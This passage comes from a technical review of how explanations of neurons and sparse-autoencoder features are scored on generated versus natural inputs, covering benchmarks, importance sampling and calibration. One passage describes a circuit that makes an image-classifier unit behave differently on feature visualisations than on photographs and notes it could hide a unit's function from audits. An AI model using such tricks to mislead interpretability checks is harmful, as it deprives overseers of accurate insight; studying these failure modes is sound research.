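| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

With FLUX.1, LINE's AUC and MAD fell on all six networks, so using the same generator for both steps raises the scores. The AUC fell by only 0.02, though, compared with LINE's lead of 0.11 over the next method. These drops may understate the effect of searching with generated pictures, because two generators can draw a label in similar ways. For example, if both always draw mugs from the side, switching between them will not expose a label that depends on the side view.

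The language model's proposals raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95, but the correlation on natural photographs rose only from 0.045 to 0.047, which is within sampling error. On three of the six networks, the correlation was higher without the proposals. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to the search's target, which is much closer to CoSy's scores than to the correlation. Joining three labels, by contrast, raised the AUC by only 0.01 but the correlation by half.

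All these correlations are low. Rare concepts and imprecise ratings can produce a low correlation even when a label is correct, so the differences between rows are more informative than the values themselves.

The comparison with Describe-and-Dissect is the clearest sign that the benchmark favours LINE. A software bug affected Describe-and-Dissect on the two transformer networks. On the other four, LINE's average AUC on generated pictures is 0.95 and Describe-and-Dissect's is 0.83, but their average correlations on natural pictures are nearly equal, at 0.056 and 0.058. LINE and the benchmark both use a text-to-image model, but this cannot be the whole explanation, since Describe-and-Dissect also uses one to help choose its labels.

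Some of the labels that LINE's search finds may be misleading. Zaigrajew and colleagues applied LINE to five features that matter for recognising daisies in another ResNet50. It labelled them "daisy", "spiny", "ground beetle", "tick spider" and "sulphur-crested cockatoo". A rival method, DEXTER, labelled the last one "flower" and the other four "daisy". A sulphur-crested cockatoo is white and yellow, like a daisy, so the feature may respond to those colours. If so, the cockatoo pictures would activate it strongly, but the label would mislead anyone who wanted to know how the network recognises daisies.

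A similar problem can arise when the same language model writes both an explanation and the text that tests it, as in the experiments by Boggust and colleagues. Suppose the model explains a feature as "sanctions", meaning penalties, and then writes test sentences about penalties. The feature activates and the explanation passes, but a reader who takes "sanctions" to mean official approval would misunderstand the feature. If a different model or a person wrote the test sentences, some might use the other meaning and lower the score.

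### Equal activations by different routes

A unit can respond equally to generated and natural pictures of a concept for different reasons. Suppose a unit adds a signal for handles to a signal for glossy surfaces. Natural mugs have clear handles but dull surfaces, so the unit's activation is 4 + 1 = 5. Generated mugs are glossy, but their handles are often out of view, which gives 1 + 4 = 5. The activations would match perfectly, and the synthetic score for "mug" would be correct.

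This agreement can mislead researchers if they therefore trust the unit's score for an explanation they have not checked. In this example, vases have no handles, so natural vases produce 0 + 1 = 1 and generated vases produce 0 + 4 = 4. The synthetic score for "vase" would be far too high, even though the unit passed its check on mugs.

Two older studies of *feature visualisations* provide evidence that such differences occur. A feature visualisation is an image that an algorithm makes by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase a unit's activation. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that a network can handle these images completely differently from photographs. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. It combines an existing unit D, which responds to doughnuts,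 with a unit F, which responds to feathers. A separate classifier outputs E = 1 for a natural photograph and E = 0 for a feature visualisation. Three further units calculate

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

where k is larger than any activation of D or F. Take k = 100, D = 3 and F = 8. For a photograph, B = max(0, 3 − 100) = 0 and C = max(0, 8 + 100 − 100) = 8, so A copies the feather unit. For a visualisation, B = 3 and C = max(0, 8 − 100) = 0, so A copies the doughnut unit. Someone who studied A through its visualisations would conclude that it detects doughnuts, although it responds to feathers in photographs.

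Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The failure is therefore possible, but there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce such a switch. The circuit is more relevant to audits, where a developer might want to hide what a unit does. The same design would presumably work against a CoSy-style test if a classifier could recognise the generated pictures.

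They then looked for a milder version of the problem in the unmodified network. For ten classes, they made ten visualisations of the output neuron and compared the activations these produced in each earlier layer with those produced by natural photographs of the same class. They measured similarity by rank correlation and rescaled it so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

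The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas were. It rose only in the last third. The visualisations therefore activated the right output neuron, but mostly through different units from the photographs.

The result is most informative for the middle layers. In the earliest layers, even two photographs of cats are barely more similar than any two photographs, so a low value there means little. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in simple features, but argue that it should match them in the layers that respond to parts of objects. They also call their check necessary but not sufficient, so a visualisation could pass it and still be untrustworthy.

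An earlier experiment suggests that these images are also less useful to people. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants images that activated a channel of Inception-V1 very strongly or very weakly, then asked them which of two new photographs would activate the channel more. Participants were right 82% of the time after seeing feature visualisations and 92% after seeing natural photographs. In a second experiment with 23 other participants, the figures were 72% and 91%.

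These figures are probably upper limits for both kinds of image, because one of the two new photographs always came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom. Pairs with more similar activations would have been harder, so this is the problem of easy alternatives again. Borowski and colleagues also acknowledge that natural examples might seem to have an unfair advantage when the test photographs are natural. They reply that the purpose of an explanation is to describe how a unit behaves on natural inputs, which is also the purpose of a synthetic score.

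Geirhos and colleagues suggest that different internal routes could explain why the visualisations helped people less. This is plausible but untested, because they measured the routes for output neurons, whereas Borowski and colleagues studied channels in hidden layers.

Neither result transfers directly to CoSy. Feature visualisations are made by optimising about 150,000 pixel values to activate the unit, and they often activate it much more strongly than photographs do. The network probably processes pictures that Stable Diffusion XL generates from a text prompt more like it processes photographs. The similarity check from *Don't trust your eyes* could test this, because it requires only the activations in each layer for generated and natural pictures of the same class.

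LINE falls between the two, since it optimises for the unit's activation but can change only the words of the prompt. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared it with DiffExplainer, which adjusts its prompts by following the unit's gradient. DiffExplainer often reached higher activations but produced pictures with more visual noise that people could not interpret. The similarity check would therefore be most useful for labels from searches like LINE's, particularly if future versions search for longer or have more freedom to change the picture.

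## Combining synthetic and natural inputs in one evaluation

Rare concepts are easy to test with synthetic inputs and hard to test with even a large natural dataset, but only the natural dataset reveals what else activates a unit. An evaluation can therefore measure precision on synthetic inputs and recall on natural ones.

### Precision from generated text, recall from a corpus

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues applied this design to GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 GPT-2 XL neurons and scored each explanation by how closely GPT-4's predicted activations tracked the real ones. Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8.

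To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and write a sentence around each one. Any activation above zero counted as active. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for phrases that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge which of them fit the explanation. They checked the resulting sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones. They then combined the two measures:

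F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either measure is low. For the unit that responds to dogs and cats, "pet" gets an F1 of 1, while "dog" and "animal" both get 0.67. Generating more pictures doesn't change these scores, but it does change an IoU that uses the prompts as labels.

GPT-4's explanations averaged 0.64 for precision, 0.50 for recall and 0.56 for F1. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so GPT-4's clearly contained some information about the neurons. But these were among the top 0.6% of explanations by GPT-4's own scores, and they still didn't fit half of what activated the neurons. The figures date from 2023 and concern ordinary neurons, so they are a poor guide to what current language models write about SAE features.

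Across the 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and GPT-4's score was only −0.1. GPT-4's score could still be useful, because all 300 explanations scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation tends to be weak over such a narrow range. F1 also counts the weakest positive activation as much as the strongest, while half of the examples used for GPT-4's score came from the neuron's strongest activations.

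Huang and colleagues use an example to show why the precision half needs generated text. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its explanation is "years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score used five strongly activating examples and five random ones. If 0.1% of the corpus mentions 2001, the random examples have only about a 0.5% chance of including it, so the mistake would almost always go unnoticed. A generator that follows the explanation writes "2001" in about half of its sentences, so precision falls to 0.5.

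Measuring recall requires natural text because the inputs an explanation misses are hard to guess. When Huang and colleagues inspected 100 explanations with recall errors, they found at least six in which the neuron also responded to the opposite of the concept, such as "above" for an explanation about "below". In most cases, however, the neuron responded to something with no clear relation to its explanation, so a language model that saw only the explanation would be unlikely to write about it.

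The combined F1 score still has the weaknesses of both sources. If recall is 0.5 and generated text raises precision from 0.5 to 0.9, F1 rises from 0.50 to 0.64. Recall also depends on the corpus. Reporting precision and recall alongside F1 is therefore better, because F1 alone does not show which of the two is in doubt.

### Importance sampling of natural inputs

Natural inputs can provide the whole evaluation if the dataset contains the concept and somebody can afford to label them. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted to calculate the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of a concept across ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Paying three people to label every photograph would cost about $600 per explanation.

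If 50 of the photographs show mugs, about 91% of random samples of 90 contain no mug at all. Importance sampling instead selects promising photographs more often and then gives them less weight. Let a(x) be the neuron's activation on photograph x and c(x) the concept label, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is the average of a(x) × c(x) over the dataset, and the estimate from n sampled photographs is

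estimate = (1/n) × sum of [p(x)/q(x)] × a(x) × c(x)

Here p(x) is 1/50,000, the chance of picking x in a uniform draw, and q(x) is the chance of picking it under the new scheme. Weighting synthetic inputs to resemble natural ones uses the same principle, but here the researcher knows p and sets q, so doesn't need to estimate the weights.

The ideal q is proportional to the size of a(x) × c(x), because every term in the sum then has the same size and a few draws are enough. Since c(x) is unknown until someone labels the photograph, Oikarinen and colleagues substitute a prediction from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. They also add a small constant so that every photograph could be selected. Inaccurate predictions make the estimate noisier, but the weights keep it from being biased towards photographs that SigLIP scores highly.

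Estimating how common mugs are gives a simpler example of the weights. Suppose SigLIP picks out 100 photographs as likely to show mugs, including all 50 that do, and the researcher draws 45 photographs from these and 45 from the other 49,900. The weights are 0.004 for the likely photographs and about 2 for the others. If 22 of the 45 likely photographs show mugs and none of the others do, the estimated share is 22 × 0.004/90 = 0.00098, close to the true 0.001.

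Wrongly labelling one of the unlikely photographs "mug" would add 2/90 = 0.022 to the estimated share, making it 23 times too high. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, made errors on about 13% of labels, so we would expect a single rater to make about six such mistakes among 45 photographs.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use Bayes' rule to turn the ratings into a probability that the concept is present. If 1% of photographs are expected to contain the concept and two raters both see it, the probability is

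0.87² × 0.01 / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 0.31

If the starting probability comes from SigLIP's rating instead, the same two votes raise one photograph's probability from 0.5 to 0.98 and another's from 0.001 to 0.04.

Importance sampling needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling for the same accuracy, and using Bayes' rule with SigLIP's ratings reduced the number by another factor of about five. Evaluating each explanation then cost $0.72, with two raters for each of 90 photographs. The test with real raters covered only five neurons with unambiguous concepts, such as "lizard", so the savings may be smaller for vague explanations.

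Oikarinen and colleagues used this procedure to compare five explanation methods on 100 neurons in each of two ImageNet networks. The table gives the average correlations, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02. "Fixed" means every photograph started with a probability of 1%, and "SigLIP" means SigLIP's ratings supplied the starting probabilities.

| Method | ResNet50, fixed | ResNet50, SigLIP | ViT-B/16, fixed | ViT-B/16, SigLIP |
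|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. Here it could use only one concept, but it still came first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest it did so because it fits the neuron's whole range of activations, while the methods based on language models focus on the strongest activations and produce explanations that are too specific.

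Linear Explanations' lead is probably real but smaller than it appears in the SigLIP columns. The method used SigLIP's labels to choose its concepts, so starting probabilities from SigLIP may favour it. With the fixed starting probability, it leads the next method by 0.02 to 0.03, which is little more than the standard errors. Oikarinen and Weng also developed Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect.

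If no model can guess which inputs contain the concept, researchers can sample by activation alone. Oikarinen and colleagues found this less efficient than using SigLIP but much better than uniform sampling. It works least well for finding inputs that contain the concept but don't activate the unit. For example, the right weights would correct the bias in *FADE*'s corpus score on average, but a sample expected to contain only 0.2 such sentences would usually contain none.

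### Calibrating synthetic scores on a natural subset

Labelling natural inputs for every unit may still be too expensive. A cheaper design scores all units on synthetic inputs, scores a random subset on natural inputs too, and uses the average difference to correct the overall mean:

corrected mean = mean synthetic score of all units + mean (natural − synthetic) over the checked units

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops a general version of this method for combining many easily obtained predictions with a few trusted measurements. When the method is used to estimate a mean, survey statisticians call it the difference estimator. Here, each unit's synthetic score serves as a prediction of its natural score.

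Suppose 1,000 units have a mean synthetic AUC of 0.85. A researcher picks 50 of them at random and measures their natural AUCs, which are 0.08 lower on average than their synthetic AUCs. The standard deviation of this difference across units is 0.12. The corrected mean is 0.85 − 0.08 = 0.77. The standard error is 0.12/√50 = 0.017, so the 95% confidence interval is 0.77 ± 0.03. If the 1,000 units are a sample from a much larger SAE, the interval should be slightly wider, but with so many units the difference is negligible.

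The synthetic scores are useful only if they correlate strongly enough with the natural ones. Suppose both kinds of score have a standard deviation of 0.15. The 50 natural scores alone would give an interval of ± 0.04, so the correction improves the precision somewhat. A standard deviation of 0.12 for the differences implies a correlation of 0.68 between the scores. If the correlation were below 0.5, the differences would vary more than the natural scores do, and the researcher would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the synthetic scores.

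*PPI++* (2023) avoids this all-or-nothing choice with a parameter λ between the two estimates:

estimate = mean natural score of checked units + λ × (mean synthetic score of all units − mean synthetic score of checked units)

Setting λ = 0 ignores the synthetic scores, and λ = 1 applies the full correction. When the standard deviations are equal, the best λ equals the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, the full correction makes the interval 18% wider than using natural scores alone, while λ = 0.3 makes it 5% narrower.

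Random errors in the natural scores widen the interval but largely cancel in the average. Errors that affect all the checked units at once don't cancel. Van der Ben and colleagues' scores from different random draws suggest such errors occur. Drawing a separate sample of natural inputs for each checked unit reduces this risk.

#### Why the correction applies only to the average

Subtracting 0.08 from every unit's synthetic score would leave the ranking unchanged, and the adjusted score would be wrong for most units. If the differences (natural minus synthetic) are roughly normal, about 95% lie between −0.32 and 0.16. A unit with a synthetic AUC of 0.90 could therefore have a natural AUC anywhere from 0.58 to 1. Checking 500 units instead of 50 would give a more precise estimate of the average difference but leave this range about as wide.

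*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) gives a way to construct such a range without assuming a normal distribution. The method sorts the differences between real and synthetic results on earlier tasks, then adds a low and a high difference to the synthetic result for the new task. With 50 checked units, a 95% interval uses the smallest and largest differences. With fewer than 39, the method gives no finite 95% interval.

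Tan and Zrnic's guarantee requires the checked tasks and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Choosing the checked tasks at random ensures this. Even then, the guarantee is an average over tasks, so the interval can miss the true value more often for some kinds of task than for others. Tan and Zrnic tried the method on opinion surveys answered by a language model in place of people. Intervals computed as if these answers came from people were too narrow and missed the true values, while the calibrated intervals were wider and contained them at the intended rate.

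If the researcher has a few natural inputs for the unit, Tan and Zrnic suggest calculating one interval from those inputs and another from the calibrated synthetic score, then keeping only the overlap. For example, two 97.5% intervals of 0.70 to 0.92 and 0.78 to 1 give a 95% interval of 0.78 to 0.92.

#### When only common concepts can be checked

The correction fails if researchers can check only units whose concepts are common, because the generator may draw rare concepts worse. Suppose labelled photographs exist for the concepts of 300 of the 1,000 units, and that both groups have a mean synthetic AUC of 0.85. The natural AUC is lower by 0.08 for the common concepts and by 0.20 for the rest. The true mean is then

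0.85 − 0.3 × 0.08 − 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.69

but 50 checks on common concepts would still give 0.77 ± 0.03. The same bias arises if the researcher draws 50 units at random and then drops those whose concepts are hard to find.

One remedy is to search for natural examples until every unit in a random sample has some, even if this means checking 20 units instead of 50. Another is to limit the claim to the 300 units. Tan and Zrnic also allow more weight on checked tasks that resemble the new one, and they prove that the guarantee weakens by at most a sum of total variation distances. That result cannot correct for a badly chosen subset, because measuring those distances would require natural scores for the units that nobody can check.

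### Matched controls

Scoring a subset on natural inputs shows how large the error in the synthetic scores is, but not what causes it. Additional synthetic inputs can help identify the cause, and they are also useful when natural inputs are unavailable.

#### Generated images of other concepts

Pictures already generated for other explanations can serve as controls, with almost no extra work, to test whether a unit responds to generated pictures in general. If it does, the explanation "coffee mug" might have an AUC of 0.95 against natural photographs but only 0.60 against generated pictures of other objects.

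The researcher can also rank all 50 explanations by the unit's mean activation on their pictures. If the unit's own explanation were no better than the others, it would have a 2% chance of ranking first. This ranking accounts for the similarity between pictures of the same label. It cannot detect an error that affects only mugs, such as a generator that always draws them from the side.

#### Near-miss explanations

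Pictures of near misses, such as a teapot for a "coffee mug" unit, can also serve as controls to detect explanations that are too narrow. For the unit that responds equally to dogs and cats, the AUC of "dog" falls from 0.95 against random photographs to 0.5 against pictures of cats.

Huang and colleagues made near misses by replacing single words. One neuron's explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". They took sentences such as one about a pandemic's "negligible" effect on the economy and changed the adjective to "drastic". The neuron's activations were similar on the original and edited sentences, so it apparently responded to descriptions of a change's size, whether small or large. Differences in style or subject cannot explain the result, because the rest of each sentence stayed the same.

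Unusual examples of the concept can reveal the opposite error, an explanation that is too broad. Another neuron had the explanation "days of the week", but it activated on days only when they followed the word "on". It also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Finding both problems requires testing days without "on" and other words after "on".

Choosing good near misses is the difficult part. EleutherAI, a research group, finds them using SAE features whose directions are similar to that of the feature under test, because it considers random counterexamples a weak test of precision. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select sentences that are similar to the concept but don't contain it, and report that these refute explanations more effectively. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*,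 Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to guide the search for counterexamples to features that supposedly track reasoning. Their analysis suggests that such features may instead respond to simple cues that accompany reasoning.

Generating five near misses for each of 50 units would take about 17 hours at CoSy's reported speed of about four minutes per explanation. Somebody also has to check that the near misses lack the concept, since a generated picture of a teapot may well include a mug. Near misses rarely reveal a unit's unrelated meanings, so they cannot replace searching a corpus for inputs that activate the unit.

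#### A second generator

Using a second image generator, as Zaigrajew and colleagues did to check LINE, detects errors specific to the first, such as drawing a machine for "crane" when the second draws a bird. It also roughly doubles the computation needed to generate images.

Disagreement between two generators is more informative than agreement. If the AUC against the same controls is 0.95 with one generator and 0.70 with the other, at least one of these values must differ from the AUC for natural inputs by 0.125 or more, apart from sampling error. If both AUCs are 0.95, the generators could still share a fault, especially if they were trained on similar images.

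### When no natural examples exist

When a search finds no natural input that contains the concept, the researcher should report the result as a claim about synthetic inputs only. Tan and Zrnic point out that inferring anything about a real distribution from synthetic samples requires an assumption that connects the two. The researcher could write, for example, "On 50 pictures that Stable Diffusion XL generated from the prompt 'realistic photo of a close up of weightlifting', the neuron had an AUC of 0.93 against ImageNet's validation photographs." The researcher can add a correction estimated from other concepts, but should state that it assumes the generator draws weightlifting as well as it draws those concepts.

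Shorter summaries can easily omit that the inputs were generated. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) evaluates features on inputs generated from their descriptions and concludes that they "consistently activate in response to concept-related inputs". The conclusion would match the test more closely with the word "generated" before "concept-related inputs".

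Even a few real examples are worth looking for before settling for the restricted claim. Suppose someone finds five photographs of weightlifting without using the neuron's activations to choose them, and each activates the neuron more strongly than 90% of the controls do. If the neuron responded to these photographs no differently from the controls, the chance of this would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The result would therefore be good evidence that the neuron's response isn't limited to generated pictures. It would not show how reliable the response is, since five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.
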